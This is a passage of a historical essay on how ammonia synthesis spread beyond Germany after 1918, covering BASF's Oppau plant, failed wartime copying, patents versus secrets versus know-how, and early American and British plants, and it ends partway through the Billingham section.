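# The worldwide spread of ammonia synthesis after 1918 and the end of Germany's monopoly

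## Nitrogen fixation and Germany's position in 1918

Ammonia synthesis combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, which is used to produce nitrogen fertilizers and, once oxidized to nitric acid, explosives. The German dye company BASF (Badische Anilin- und Soda-Fabrik) opened the first plant in September 1913 at Oppau, just north of its main works at Ludwigshafen. When the First World War ended in November 1918, nobody outside Germany could yet run the process on an industrial scale. Ten years later, firms and governments in much of Europe, the United States and Japan were doing so. The case bears on a current argument about how long one company or country could stay ahead of the rest in artificial intelligence.

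### Why farms and explosives works needed fixed nitrogen

Nitrogen makes up about 80 percent of the atmosphere, but the gas is unreactive and crops cannot use it directly. They need fixed nitrogen, which is nitrogen bound in a compound such as ammonia or a nitrate. Explosives makers also need fixed nitrogen, in the form of nitric acid. The acid turns toluene, a coal-tar product, into TNT, and phenol into picric acid, another high explosive. A wartime shortage of fixed nitrogen therefore reduces the supply of both food and munitions.

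The commercial products differ considerably in nitrogen content, so the useful measure is tons of nitrogen (N). A ton of ammonia contains about 0.82 tons of N, a ton of ammonium sulphate 0.21, and a ton of the crude calcium cyanamide of the period roughly 0.2.

### The sources that competed before 1914

Europe first imported guano, or seabird droppings, from islands off Peru, but by 1880 buyers had used up the best of it and turned to sodium nitrate from the Atacama Desert. Until 1914 Chilean nitrate provided two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertilizer, according to the historian of chemistry Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*. The British chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that the deposits would run out and famine would follow. Some doubted him, and estimates of the reserves ranged from twenty years to more than a century.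 The sea route was a more obvious weakness, and in 1903 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald pointed out that a power able to close Chile's few harbours could leave its opponent almost incapable of fighting.

Coal was the next source. Gas works and coke ovens give off ammonia when they heat coal, and sulphuric acid turns that ammonia into ammonium sulphate. *The Early Development of the Casale Process* (Francisci and Travis, 2025) reports that Britain made 433,000 tons of the sulphate in 1913 and exported most of it. That sulphate contained about 92,000 tons of nitrogen. But gas and coke paid for the works and ammonia was a sideline, so a gas company would not heat more coal just because farmers wanted more fertilizer.

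Two electrical processes took nitrogen from the air. In the arc process, which the Norwegians Kristian Birkeland and Samuel Eyde developed from 1903, air passed through an electric flame and some of its nitrogen burned to nitric oxide. The gas leaving the furnace contained only 2 to 3 percent nitric oxide, and operators had to cool it quickly to keep the oxide from breaking down. Water then turned the oxide into nitric acid. The cyanamide process, developed by the German chemists Adolph Frank and Nikodem Caro, started from calcium carbide, made by heating lime and coke in an electric furnace. The hot carbide absorbed pure nitrogen and became calcium cyanamide, a solid that releases ammonia in the soil or when treated with steam.

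Both processes used a lot of electricity, the arc process far more. Francisci and Travis put its consumption at 61,000 kilowatt-hours per ton of nitrogen, against 12,000 for cyanamide. *Electric Arcs, Cyanamide, Carl Bosch and Fritz Haber* (Travis, 2015) gives just under 67,000 for BASF's own arc furnace, the Schönherr furnace. At such rates, the arc process made sense almost nowhere except at hydroelectric sites in Norway. Cyanamide production spread more widely, and by 1912 there were works in Italy, France, Germany, Scandinavia, Japan and Canada, most of them licensed by the holders of the Frank-Caro patents.

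### Why the reaction needs pressure, heat and a catalyst

Making ammonia directly from its elements looks simpler on paper:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction gives off heat and runs in both directions, so ammonia breaks down as well as forms. When the two rates match, the composition of the gas stops changing. Chemists call this state equilibrium. Under ordinary conditions, the gas at equilibrium contains hardly any ammonia.

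Pressure helps because four volumes of gas become two. If you squeeze the mixture, the equilibrium shifts towards the side that takes up less room, which is the ammonia side. The size of the effect follows from the equilibrium relation

K = p(NH₃)² / [p(N₂) × p(H₂)³]

where each p is the pressure due to one gas and K depends only on temperature. For one part nitrogen to three parts hydrogen, and so long as ammonia is a small share x of the whole, this reduces to x ≈ 0.32 × √K × P, with P the total pressure. The share of ammonia therefore rises roughly in step with the pressure, a relation that later drew rival inventors to pressures well above BASF's. The German physical chemist Fritz Haber calculated a share of about 8 percent at 600 °C and 200 atmospheres. By the same rule, ordinary pressure at that temperature would give something like 0.04 percent.

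The choice of temperature is a compromise between yield and speed. Because the reaction releases heat, lower temperatures favour ammonia, but they also make the reaction too slow to be useful. Heating speeds it up but leaves less ammonia. At 1,000 °C and ordinary pressure, Haber found only 0.005 percent. A catalyst, a solid on whose surface the gases react faster, lets the reaction run at a practical speed at 500 or 600 °C without changing the equilibrium, and at those temperatures a worthwhile amount of ammonia remains.

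### From Haber's bench to Oppau

Several chemists came close to synthesizing ammonia before Haber succeeded. Ostwald told BASF in 1900 that he had made ammonia over iron wire. The company assigned a young chemist, Carl Bosch, to check the claim, and he showed that the ammonia came from an iron-nitrogen compound. In France, Henri Le Chatelier patented a high-pressure method in 1901 but gave up when his apparatus exploded. Haber dropped the subject in 1905, then returned to it, working at high pressure, after the Berlin chemist Walther Nernst disputed his figures.

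In March 1908 BASF signed two research contracts with Haber, one on the electric arc, which he still preferred, and one on ammonia. His English assistant Robert Le Rossignol built a steel apparatus less than a metre high that circulated the gas continuously. In March 1909 they found that osmium, a rare metal, worked well as the catalyst. Bosch and a colleague, Alwin Mittasch, came to see the apparatus on 1 July. A bolt gave way and Bosch went home, but Mittasch stayed and the next day saw it run for about five hours, producing about two cubic centimetres of liquid ammonia a minute.

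BASF took four years to get from there to a factory. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) named three requirements: cheap gases, a usable catalyst and a durable apparatus. The world's supply of osmium was a few kilograms. Mittasch's group tested about 2,500 mixtures in more than 6,500 trials before settling on iron with small additions of other substances.

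The apparatus was a harder problem. Bosch's first two converters, the steel vessels in which the ammonia forms, burst after 80 hours. Under the microscope he saw that hydrogen had entered the hot steel and removed the carbon that gave it strength. No available metal kept the hydrogen out, so in February 1911 he stopped trying to block it and built the wall in two layers. A thin inner lining of soft steel held the gas in, and an outer jacket bore the pressure. Small holes in the jacket let the seeping hydrogen escape before it did harm. Bosch thought that the whole process depended "to a greater or lesser extent" on this device.

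### The path of the gas through the plant

The Oppau plant made its synthesis gas from coke. Steam blown over glowing coke gave water gas, a mixture of hydrogen and carbon monoxide, and air blown over coke gave producer gas, which is mostly nitrogen with some carbon monoxide. The carbon monoxide had to be removed because it ruins the iron catalyst; Bosch ranked it second only to sulphur. The plant used most of it to make more hydrogen by reacting it with steam over a separate catalyst (CO + H₂O ⇌ CO₂ + H₂), which reduced the carbon monoxide to about 2 percent. BASF adopted this method after a short period of separating hydrogen by liquefaction.

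Water under pressure then washed out the carbon dioxide, and an ammonia solution of copper oxide absorbed the remaining carbon monoxide. Bosch explained that pressure matters here too, because a gas with 0.01 percent carbon monoxide is practically impossible to clean at low pressure. At 200 atmospheres, the same trace exerts a partial pressure of a fiftieth of an atmosphere, and a liquid can absorb it easily.

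Piston compressors raised the mixture of nitrogen and hydrogen to about 200 atmospheres. Engineers had previously built large compressors only for air, where leaks hardly matter and interruptions do no harm. Leaking hydrogen wastes money and may explode.

In the converter, the incoming gas first passed through a bundle of tubes, where the outgoing gas heated it, and then flowed through the catalyst at around 500 °C. About 8 percent of it turned into ammonia. The early converters needed extra heat, which BASF supplied by burning a little of the gas inside them, but larger ones stayed hot without it.

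Cold water dissolved the ammonia from the gas leaving the converter. Francisci and Travis write that the plant condensed the ammonia by refrigeration from the start, but Bosch, who was there, dates refrigeration later. A pump returned the remaining nine-tenths of the gas to the converter, along with fresh gas to replace what had reacted. Without this loop, the plant would have wasted most of its hydrogen, its most expensive input. Small leaks prevented atmospheric argon and stray methane from building up in the circuit.

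All these stages depended on one another, so a stoppage at any point disrupted the entire plant for hours. Bosch judged that the economics of the process depended entirely on smooth, continuous running, which he said took years to achieve.

### War, Leuna and the Armistice

Oppau started on 9 September 1913 at 20 tons of ammonia a day, and by mid-1914 it made about 30. That is roughly 9,000 tons of N a year, a small amount beside the older sources:

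| Source | Yearly output of product | As nitrogen (N), approx. | What output depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| British by-product ammonium sulphate, 1913 | 433,000 tons | 92,000 tons | Demand for coal gas and coke |
| Calcium cyanamide, world, 1914 | 120,000 to 220,000 tons | 24,000 to 44,000 tons | Cheap power, coke and lime |
| Norwegian arc nitrate, 1913 | 115,000 tons | under 20,000 tons | Very cheap water power |
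| Oppau synthetic ammonia, mid-1914 rate | 11,000 tons | 9,000 tons | Coke and BASF's plant |

The range for cyanamide comes from Travis, who gives the higher figure in his chapter on the early processes and the lower in his lecture. The capacities he lists for individual works in 1912 total about 215,000 tons, which supports the higher figure, though one works in Dalmatia accounts for 80,000 tons of that total.

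Before the war, Oppau's ammonia went into ammonium sulphate for farmers. By September 1914 the armies had reached a stalemate and were using explosives faster than any general staff had planned for, and at the end of the year the Royal Navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate. German works had to make nitric acid for explosives by burning ammonia over a catalyst, a step that industry had tried only on a small scale; the pioneering plant at Gerthe in the Ruhr made 1,495 tons of acid in 1911. With state backing, BASF enlarged Oppau and built a second, larger works at Leuna, near Merseburg in central Germany, which began production in 1917. Leuna was far from the front, whereas Oppau, as Bosch recalled, was bombed night after night.

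BASF supplied only part of Germany's wartime nitrogen. Cyanamide was also an important source, and Travis (2015), in *The Synthetic Nitrogen Industry in World War I*, calls the idea that Haber's process almost alone kept Germany fighting a persistent myth. Germany's monopoly was only in ammonia synthesis. At the Armistice it had two ammonia-synthesis works in production and the rest of the world had none, although Oppau had been running for five years and the Allies had made great efforts to copy it. Lacking the process harmed the Allies less than it would have harmed Germany, because they could still ship nitrate from Chile despite the submarines.

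### Four meanings of "lead"

To say that Germany led in nitrogen in 1918 can mean four things, and they need not go together.

A monopoly can mean being the only producer. BASF was the only maker of synthetic ammonia from September 1913, and in this sense its monopoly ended when a second firm's plant began working, however small the plant. BASF was never the only maker of ammonia, since British gas works sold farmers ammonium sulphate, which served the same purpose in the field.

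Which producer is the largest by tonnage depends on what is counted. In mid-1914 Oppau made all the world's synthetic ammonia, but about a tenth as much nitrogen as Britain's gas works and coke ovens. A firm can also lose its monopoly and remain the largest producer for years.

Bosch said in 1932 that hydrogen was the largest part of the cost of producing a ton of nitrogen, and that converting the finished gas mixture into ammonia had become a minor part. A latecomer with cheap hydrogen might therefore undercut a firm with better converters, and the cheapest place to make ammonia could differ from country to country.

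Profit depends on the selling price as well as on cost, and before the war Chilean nitrate set that price. A producer with low costs earns the difference, but loses it if new plants drive the price down far enough, even if its own works is still the largest and best. Some of the income can also go to patent owners instead of plant operators. The owners of the Frank-Caro patents licensed them to cyanamide works from Norway to Niagara Falls, which gave them a claim on income from factories that others had paid to build.

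## Patents, secrets and know-how: why wartime copying failed

On 6 October 1917 the US Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which allowed American firms to use enemy-owned patents without their owners' permission if this helped the war effort. BASF's patents could no longer keep American firms out of ammonia synthesis. Yet at the Armistice thirteen months later, no American firm could run the process on an industrial scale, so something other than patents must have held them back.

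### Three barriers to imitation

A patent is a published document that describes an invention. In return for the description, the owner gets the right to stop others from using the invention for a fixed term, which in the United States was then 17 years. The state grants this right, so the state can also withdraw it.

A secret is unpublished information that its owner could pass on in a sentence or a sample, such as the composition of a catalyst. It has no expiry date, and its owner does not need a court to protect it. But once a rival learns it, from an employee or through chemical analysis, the owner cannot make it secret again.

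Know-how is the practical knowledge of building and running a plant. Most of it is unwritten, and newcomers learn it slowly even from a willing teacher. A government that confiscates a company's patents does not get the know-how, because engineers, foremen and operators carry it in their heads. A rival has to hire those people, work beside them or repeat their mistakes.

Secrets and know-how are easy to confuse because patents and papers leave out both. One way to tell them apart is that a single honest answer is enough to convey a secret, but not know-how. A BASF chemist could have written the catalyst recipe on a postcard, but he could not have fit in an explanation of how to keep the Oppau plant running through the night.

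### What BASF held

Patents, secrecy and know-how all protected BASF's process, and most parts of it relied on more than one of these. The table gives the barrier that probably mattered most for each part.

| What BASF had | Main barrier | How a rival could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Process patents covering apparatus, pressures and temperatures | Patent | Pay, wait for expiry, or have a government suspend them |
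| Iron catalyst with small additions | Secret, with some patent cover | Analyse a sample, or test mixtures in large numbers |
| Converter steel and lining | Know-how, with some patent cover | Build converters, see how they fail, and rebuild them |
| Gas purification | Know-how | Run the washing stages until the gas stays clean |
| Large compressors for hydrogen | Know-how | Develop them with an engineering firm |
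| Trained staff | Know-how | Hire them |

It is not entirely clear how much the patents revealed about the catalyst. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, quote the historian Williams Haynes, who wrote that BASF's patents set out the apparatus, temperatures and pressures meticulously but "cleverly avoided particulars as to the catalysts employed or their preparation". But Travis (2021), in *First Steps*, mentions German patents for catalyst recipes and thinks that an American government chemist later used them. Both accounts can be right, since a patent can cover many mixtures without identifying the one the factory uses.

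The converter is harder to classify. Bosch's two-layer wall is simple to describe, and if the patents covered the apparatus as fully as Haynes believed, a reader could have learned a good deal about it from them. But building such a vessel to last for months at 200 atmospheres and 500 °C was harder than describing it. Gas purification was also harder to do than to describe. By 1925 an American college teacher could summarize BASF's steps in a few lines, but a plant had to carry them out without interruption.

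### General Chemical and the plant at Sheffield

General Chemical, formed in 1899 by the merger of twelve firms, was the first American company to attempt ammonia synthesis. According to Travis, interest in the process grew after BASF demonstrated Haber's method at an international congress of applied chemistry in New York in 1912. General Chemical's staff searched the literature and the patent applications. Frederick W. de Jahn and his colleagues then developed a process similar to BASF's, with their own catalyst, made from iron and sodamide, a compound of sodium, nitrogen and hydrogen. The company built a small pilot plant in 1915 and 1916.

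Published sources had therefore given the chemists the right reaction, much the same operating conditions and the right main metal for the catalyst, iron. Their additions to the iron, however, differed from those in the catalyst that American government chemists later adopted. That catalyst, which Travis describes as similar to BASF's, contained about 4 percent potassium aluminate.

Ernst, who had worked in the US Army's Nitrate Division, describes in *Fixation of Atmospheric Nitrogen* (1928) how the government then became involved. In June 1916 Congress gave the President $20 million to investigate ways of making nitrates for munitions and fertilizer. A committee of scientists and engineers studied the choices, and two investigators went to Europe. Meanwhile, General Chemical was preparing to build a plant at Shadyside, New York, to make 7.5 tons of ammonia a day. The investigations led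 to a recommendation that the War Department take over the company's process and test it in a pilot plant.

This became US Nitrate Plant No. 1 at Sheffield, Alabama. President Woodrow Wilson chose the town on 28 September 1917, and construction began late that year, according to the University of North Alabama's *Nitrate Plant* archive. The planned output of 30 tons of ammonia a day, or about 9,000 tons of nitrogen a year, was very large for a pilot plant and equalled Oppau's in mid-1914. In *Recent Progress in Nitrogen Fixation* (1925), Child put the cost at about $13 million.

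The builders never finished the plant. Before the Armistice they had one unit ready for trial, with a capacity of 7.5 tons a day, a quarter of the planned capacity. Ernst reports that this unit produced only a small amount of ammonia and never ran continuously. Child writes that General Chemical supervised the construction and that the plant "never operated in a satisfactory manner".

The best clue to the cause is what General Chemical later had to fix. Travis writes that the wartime work failed, but that by 1919 the company's chemists had used it to solve several technical problems, and had found a suitable steel for the converter shell and improved the catalyst. This suggests that the Sheffield unit had been weak in both. The catalyst problem arose largely because BASF had kept its catalyst secret, and the steel problem because General Chemical lacked the know-how BASF had gained when its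 own converters burst.

### Britain and France

Britain and France had no more success. Travis notes in his book on the war years that by November 1918 both had nitrogen works planned, under construction or expanding. Both had also started research on ammonia synthesis, some of which contributed to rival processes in the 1920s. Francisci and Travis judge that the combined abilities of the Allies in this field were "decidedly inferior" to Germany's. That describes the outcome fairly but does not explain the cause. Sheffield remains the better test because engineers there had an industrial-sized unit and tried to run it.

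### Time, steel and priority

One could explain the failure without referring to know-how, by arguing that the Allies ran out of time, could not get the right steel, and had other things to spend money on. There is some truth in each of these claims.

Little more than thirteen months passed between Wilson's choice of Sheffield and the Armistice. BASF had needed four years to get from Haber's working apparatus to Oppau, with Bosch in charge and a large company behind him. Thirteen months was too little time to expect the same of a team with a small pilot plant.

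But how long a builder needs depends on what it already knows. BASF built Leuna in wartime too, and Child says that the works was three-quarters in operation when the war ended. BASF had state backing, but it also had engineers who had already built one ammonia plant. General Chemical did not start up a commercial plant, at Syracuse in New York State, until August 1921, at least five years after its pilot plant. By then it had received details of BASF's catalyst from British investigators who had visited Oppau in 1919. Without that help it might have taken longer, though how much longer is unknown.

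Over the same months, the government built US Nitrate Plant No. 2 at nearby Muscle Shoals, using the cyanamide process. It was over four times the size of Plant No. 1, with a planned output of 40,000 tons of nitrogen a year, and cost about $70 million. It too came too late to supply the war, but a two-month government test in 1919 gave satisfactory results. American engineers could build such a large nitrogen plant quickly because they already knew the process, which the American Cyanamid Company had been running at Niagara Falls since 1909.

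The comparison is imperfect because the cyanamide process has no vessel that must hold hot hydrogen at 200 atmospheres, so its equipment is easier for steelmakers and machine builders to make. A defender of the steel explanation could argue that this difference was decisive. But General Chemical lacked a *suitable* steel, and BASF's experience shows that ordering a better grade would not have been enough to solve the problem. Bosch had needed a new design of vessel because no available metal would do. Much of the apparent shortage of material was therefore a lack of knowledge about how to use it.

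The United States gave ammonia synthesis low priority, putting more than five times as much money into cyanamide. It could treat synthesis as a gamble because it had ammonia from coke ovens and nitrate from Chile. The Allies had a warning early in the war, when German ships held up Chilean exports for several months and caused what Ernst calls a very alarming situation, but the supply recovered and some of the urgency passed. However, Child says that the government built Plant No. 2 because it lacked confidence in the process at Plant No. 1. If he is right, synthesis got low priority partly because the government did not know how to make the process work.

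Lack of time is enough to explain why Sheffield supplied no ammonia during the war. It does not explain well why the one finished unit failed to run continuously, or why General Chemical was still changing its steel and catalyst in 1919. The evidence is circumstantial, and the government had much less reason to pay for repairs once the fighting stopped, but missing know-how and one well-kept secret explain more of the record than shortages do.

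### The seized patents and the Chemical Foundation

In March 1918 the US Congress empowered the Alien Property Custodian, the official in charge of enemy assets, to sell enemy property, including patents. A week before the Armistice, Congress provided for the confiscation of all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation administered the chemical patents for the government. From 1919 to 1926 it licensed them to American firms at below-market rates, with no limit on how many firms could license the same patent.

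Moser and Voena count more than 4,500 confiscated chemical patents and find that 326 firms licensed 727 of them. The Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, a summary of later research, reports that 1,246 of 4,706 were licensed. By either count, most of the patents went unlicensed, even at a low price.

Firms that obtained German patents often could not use them. Moser and Voena describe several cases from dyes and drugs. When the chemical company Du Pont tried to make indigo, a blue dye, its first batches came out green. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make cincophen, a gout drug, from a confiscated patent. His failure alone does not show whether he lacked know-how or the patent left out a secret.

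The Winthrop Chemical Company is a clearer example. It had acquired the German firm Bayer's patents and production machinery and was supposed to make 63 drugs, but could not work out how. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody left knew how to run the machines. Winthrop already had its equipment in place and did not have to finish before an armistice. The obscurity of the patents caused part of its trouble, but the loss of experienced staff caused a large part too. Making ammonia at high pressure poses different problems from making drugs, but if anything, those problems should make experienced staff more valuable.

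A patent could still be useful as a defence against lawsuits. The Foundation held seized patents on several nitrogen processes, and in 1923 the directors of Niagara Ammonia, a new American company set up to use the Italian chemist Luigi Casale's process, discussed buying a licence for one of them. They did not need to learn German methods, because their converters and compressors were coming from Italy. But no court had yet ruled on Casale's American patents, and the directors feared litigation. They approved the licence "only as a measure of defense", according to minutes quoted by Travis.

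### What the licences did to invention

Confiscation on this scale gave economists an unusual chance to study the effects of compulsory licensing, which lets firms use foreign inventions without the owners' consent. Moser and Voena assembled 128,953 American patents from 1875 to 1939 and sorted them into 7,248 narrow subclasses of chemical technology, following the US patent office's classification. The Foundation had licensed at least one German patent in 336 of these subclasses.

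Their method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in patenting by American inventors in the licensed subclasses with the change in the rest. In simplified form the equation is

patents(c,t) = β × licensed(c) × after(t) + γ × foreign(c,t) + subclass effect + year effect + error

Here c is a subclass and t is a year. licensed(c) is 1 if the subclass received a licence and 0 otherwise, after(t) is 1 from 1919 onwards, and foreign(c,t) is the number of patents by foreign inventors. The subclass effects remove lasting differences between technologies, and the year effects remove changes that affected all of chemistry at once, such as a general tariff. β is the number of extra patents a year associated with licensing after accounting for these differences and changes.

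They estimate the increase at 0.151 American patents per subclass per year, or 0.255 if they leave out the foreign patents. An average subclass produced 0.619 American patents a year after the war, so the increase is between 24 and 40 percent. Their headline figure is a more cautious 20 percent.

Firms took out most of their licences between 1919 and 1922, but the effect on patenting became statistically significant only in 1927 and reached full strength for patents granted from 1931. Allowing for the two or three years between application and grant, Moser and Voena put the main effect six to nine years after most of the licensing. They see this delay as a sign of learning by doing, in which firms first struggle to make a foreign product and only later improve on it. Their results for Du Pont support this reading, since the company's own licences affected its patenting roughly four times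 as much as other firms' licences did. They also cite Haynes's view that American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the Haber-Bosch process.

Moser and Voena discuss weaknesses in their design. American firms chose which patents to license. They may have chosen fields with strong demand, which would make the effect look too large, or fields where Americans were far behind, which would make it look too small. The war had also weakened German competitors, perhaps more in the licensed subclasses than elsewhere. German inventors took out 103 American patents in those subclasses in 1911 and only 2 in 1919, but they were back to 103 by 1930, which eases this concern. Moser and Voena also repeated the test on French inventors, who could not obtain the licences, and found no effect.

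A more important limitation here is that the study counts patents, and a country can produce many patents while manufacturing little. The study also focuses on organic chemistry, especially dyes, whereas ammonia is inorganic. The ammonia patents therefore probably lie outside the sample, although the patent classes are broad enough that a few could have been included. Indigo is the only product tested separately. The study is good evidence of how slowly American chemical firms learned from German patents in general, but only indirect evidence about nitrogen.

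Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation*, used German patent records to study how the seizures affected inventors in Germany. They found that compulsory licensing was associated with a 28 percent increase in German invention. They add that a simple comparison may understate the effect, because wartime demand had steered licensing towards fields with poorer prospects for German invention. The figure is an average across fields, so it does not show what BASF would have done had its patents been safe. It does count against the idea that Germany lost its lead in chemistry because confiscation discouraged its inventors.

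In January 1927 Nikodem Caro, the co-inventor of the cyanamide process, told an audience in Berlin that other countries had built their nitrogen industries on "stolen" Haber-Bosch patents and on the work of "chemists and engineers in uniform". *Non-BASF Ammonia Technologies* (Travis, 2018) reports that Caro credited only Casale and the Frenchman Georges Claude with original work. The patents do little to explain how the technology spread, since American firms had free use of them from October 1917 and still could not make the process work. The men in uniform had been inside the Oppau plant, and what they saw there was considerably more useful than the patents.

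## Copying with German knowledge after 1918

Oppau lay in the French zone of occupation, and in 1919 British and American chemists, engineers and officers went there to see how BASF made ammonia. Over the next five years, groups that had learned something from those visits got the process working at Syracuse in New York State, in Washington, and at Billingham in north-east England.

Copying here means reproducing the leader's own design, which for BASF's process meant keeping its iron catalyst, moderate pressure and recirculation of the gas. A firm that invented around BASF's process made ammonia with a different design, usually at much higher pressure. Ernst did not accept this distinction and thought that all the later methods were modifications of Haber's.

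Visitors to Oppau could see which of the many patented methods BASF actually used and how large the equipment was. Some also took home pieces of catalyst for analysis. Theodore Sill of the US Chemical Warfare Service called Oppau a wonder of modern technology after his visit, but seeing the plant did not teach visitors how to run one.

### Syracuse

General Chemical, whose wartime unit at Sheffield had failed, got its knowledge of Oppau second-hand. Late in 1919 it and the Solvay Process Company, a Syracuse soda maker, set up the Atmospheric Nitrogen Company to build an ammonia plant at Syracuse. Solvay Process exchanged technical information freely with the British firm Brunner Mond, whose investigators had taken catalyst samples at Oppau in 1919. Both firms made soda under licence from the Belgian company Solvay et Cie, whose arrangements provided for this exchange.

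The firm's chemists analysed samples from Germany between February and August 1919 and examined Oppau catalysts again in May 1920. Travis (2021) found their reports in the Solvay Process archives, so the American company evidently received them. The Syracuse plant also followed BASF in making hydrogen from water gas, using coke from nearby ovens. But it initially took its nitrogen from liquefied air, and General Chemical's own chemists had found the steel for the converter shell.

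The plant started up on 8 August 1921 with a rated output of 9 tons of ammonia a day, less than half of what Oppau had made at its opening. By then General Chemical and Solvay Process belonged to a new combine, Allied Chemical & Dye. Its chairman, William Henry Nichols, told a chemists' luncheon about the plant in September and "caused a deal of surprise", according to a trade paper that Travis quotes.

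A year later the German writer Bruno Waeser suggested that the process was in technical difficulty, but there is stronger evidence of a problem with the product. American buyers wanted anhydrous (water-free) ammonia for refrigeration. The Syracuse ammonia contained impurities, and a manager at the meat packer Armour recalled in 1924 that the trade had "condemned" it until the company installed an extra still. Experience at Oppau was little help, because BASF made most of its ammonia into fertilizer, for which traces of water did not matter.

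The Syracuse plant then grew quickly. Travis gives its capacity in 1927 as 30 tons a day, and Ernst as 40. Even the lower figure comes to about 10,500 tons a year, close to the entire American output of anhydrous ammonia for industrial refrigeration in 1923, which was about 12,000 tons. Allied Chemical could not expand much further without selling to farmers. By 1925 it had begun work on a much larger plant at Hopewell, Virginia, which opened late in 1928 and soon made ammonium sulphate and sodium nitrate. The historian Williams Haynes described Syracuse as an experimental plant that gave the company operating experience for Hopewell.

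A working plant came two years after the Oppau samples, and fertilizer production seven years after that. The plant was built quickly partly because General Chemical could learn from its wartime failure. The delay before Hopewell was due at least as much to the market as to engineering, since American farmers already had ammonium sulphate from coke ovens, nitrate from Chile and cyanamide from Niagara Falls.

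### The laboratory in Washington

In March 1919 the US Army's Nitrate Division began work at the Fixed Nitrogen Research Laboratory in Washington. American officers visited Oppau that year. Travis writes that they were not always welcome, but that they made useful observations and probably took catalyst samples secretly. The samples ended up on the laboratory's test benches.

There the chemist Alfred T. Larson developed a catalyst similar to BASF's. Travis has no doubt that Larson worked from the Oppau samples and German patents. An American patent quoted by Ernst describes making this type of catalyst by melting iron in a stream of oxygen, stirring in about 1 percent each of potassium oxide and aluminium oxide, letting the mass cool and breaking it into small pieces. Such a catalyst could work for more than a year. Chemists could follow the recipe even though nobody knew why the catalyst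 worked.

Even with a catalyst sample, builders had to work out by trial such things as how fast to pass the gas over it. At 300 atmospheres and 475 °C, with 10,000 cubic feet of gas an hour flowing over each cubic foot of one catalyst, about 25 percent of the gas that came out was ammonia, or 2,500 cubic feet an hour. At ten times the flow, the share fell to 10 percent, but the output rose fourfold to 10,000 cubic feet an hour. The faster flow also made it harder to keep the converter hot, because the heat released in forming each volume of ammonia now had to warm ten volumes of gas instead of four. A British government committee recommended a flow of 150,000 cubic feet an hour or more per cubic foot of catalyst, though most working plants ran well below that.

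The American process was close to BASF's in its chemistry but much less so in its equipment. Bosch had used a two-layer wall. A converter design that Ernst published for small American plants instead sent the cool incoming gas along the inside of the shell, which kept the steel below 300 °C, above which it weakens markedly. The vessel was about 6 feet tall, compared with 40 feet for Leuna's converters.

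The laboratory's staff needed just over five years to solve most of the problems and develop a unit that made 3 tons of ammonia a day. BASF had reached 20 tons a day in four years, without anyone else's plant to study. This comparison makes BASF look somewhat better than it should, since BASF was a large company building a factory and the laboratory was a research institute in peacetime.

From 1924 the laboratory gave its results free of charge to any firm that wanted them. The Pacific Nitrogen Corporation in Seattle was the first to use them, and the laboratory's staff supervised the construction of its entire plant. Many of its chemists later went into industry, and Larson joined the chemical company Du Pont. Firms could therefore get help from experienced people as well as drawings and a recipe. The following plants used the laboratory's process:

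| Firm and place | Source of hydrogen | Ammonia in 1927, tons a day |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Nitrogen, Seattle | Its own electrolytic cells | 3 |
| Mathieson Alkali, Niagara Falls | By-product of caustic soda | 10 |
| Roessler & Hasslacher, Niagara Falls | By-product of sodium | 3 |
| Great Western Electrochemical, California | By-product of caustic soda | 1 |
| Commercial Solvents, Illinois | By-product of fermenting corn | None; built for 15, then switched to methanol |

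Their combined output was equivalent to about 4,900 tons of nitrogen a year, or a little over half of Oppau's rate in mid-1914. All of it was used for refrigeration or to make other chemicals. Roessler & Hasslacher, for example, used its ammonia to make sodium cyanide.

### Why the small plants could not supply farmers

The obstacle was hydrogen, which made up about half the cost of the ammonia. Electrolysis, which splits water with an electric current, gives very pure hydrogen and suits small plants that stop and start. But it uses a lot of power. Ernst gives figures from which the amount can be worked out. A ton of ammonia needed about 88,000 cubic feet of hydrogen, including some that the plant burned in air to remove the oxygen and leave nitrogen. Large American installations used 140 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 cubic feet, so

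88 × 140 ≈ 12,300 kilowatt-hours per ton of ammonia

or about 15,000 per ton of nitrogen. Ernst's figure for the whole process is 16,000, which is more than the 14,000 he gives for cyanamide. A plant that made its hydrogen from water gas needed only 3,000 kilowatt-hours and 3 tons of coke.

Doubling the output of electrolytic hydrogen took about twice as many cells, so a larger plant saved little on this part of the cost. By-product hydrogen was cheaper, but no single chemical works had much of it to spare, and the largest ammonia plant running on it made about 10 tons a day. Small plants also cost more per ton to staff and build. According to Ernst, a half-ton plant needed as many operators as a 5-ton plant and cost nearly as much to build as a 1-ton plant.

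Ernst considered a farmer with 8,000 kilowatt-hours of spare electricity a day, enough to make half a ton of ammonia, which would yield 2 tons of ammonium sulphate. The plant would cost about $100,000, and the fertilizer would cost nearly twice as much as ammonium sulphate bought on the market and delivered. Ernst concluded that the only justification for the plant would be to give the farmer an interesting occupation.

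For a time, refrigeration customers paid enough to cover these costs. In 1923 anhydrous ammonia sold for an average of about 27 cents a pound, or about $650 per ton of nitrogen. Chilean nitrate cost $48 a ton at American ports early in 1924, or about $310 per ton of nitrogen. A plant that profited from selling to ice works and meat packers could therefore easily lose money selling to farmers. The price of ammonia then fell, and one works at Niagara Falls had to shut down its electrolytic cells despite a favourable power contract.

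Electrolysis could be practical for making fertilizer where electricity was cheap and the plant was large. In 1927 Norsk Hydro, the Norwegian company that had used the arc process, was switching to ammonia synthesis with electrolytic hydrogen. It expected to fix 140,000 tons of nitrogen a year with the same power it had previously used to fix 35,000. American firms had the same chemistry but could usually earn more by selling their electricity or using it for other purposes.

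### Billingham

Britain's route to the process began during the war, when the government chose Billingham as the site for a nitrogen works. It never built the factory, but it had committed about £1 million to the project by the time it sold the site. The Ministry of Munitions also sent a commission to Oppau, and the commission's confidential report arrived in February 1919, according to a parliamentary exchange of 7 April recorded in Hansard (1925). The buyer's contract gave it access to that report.

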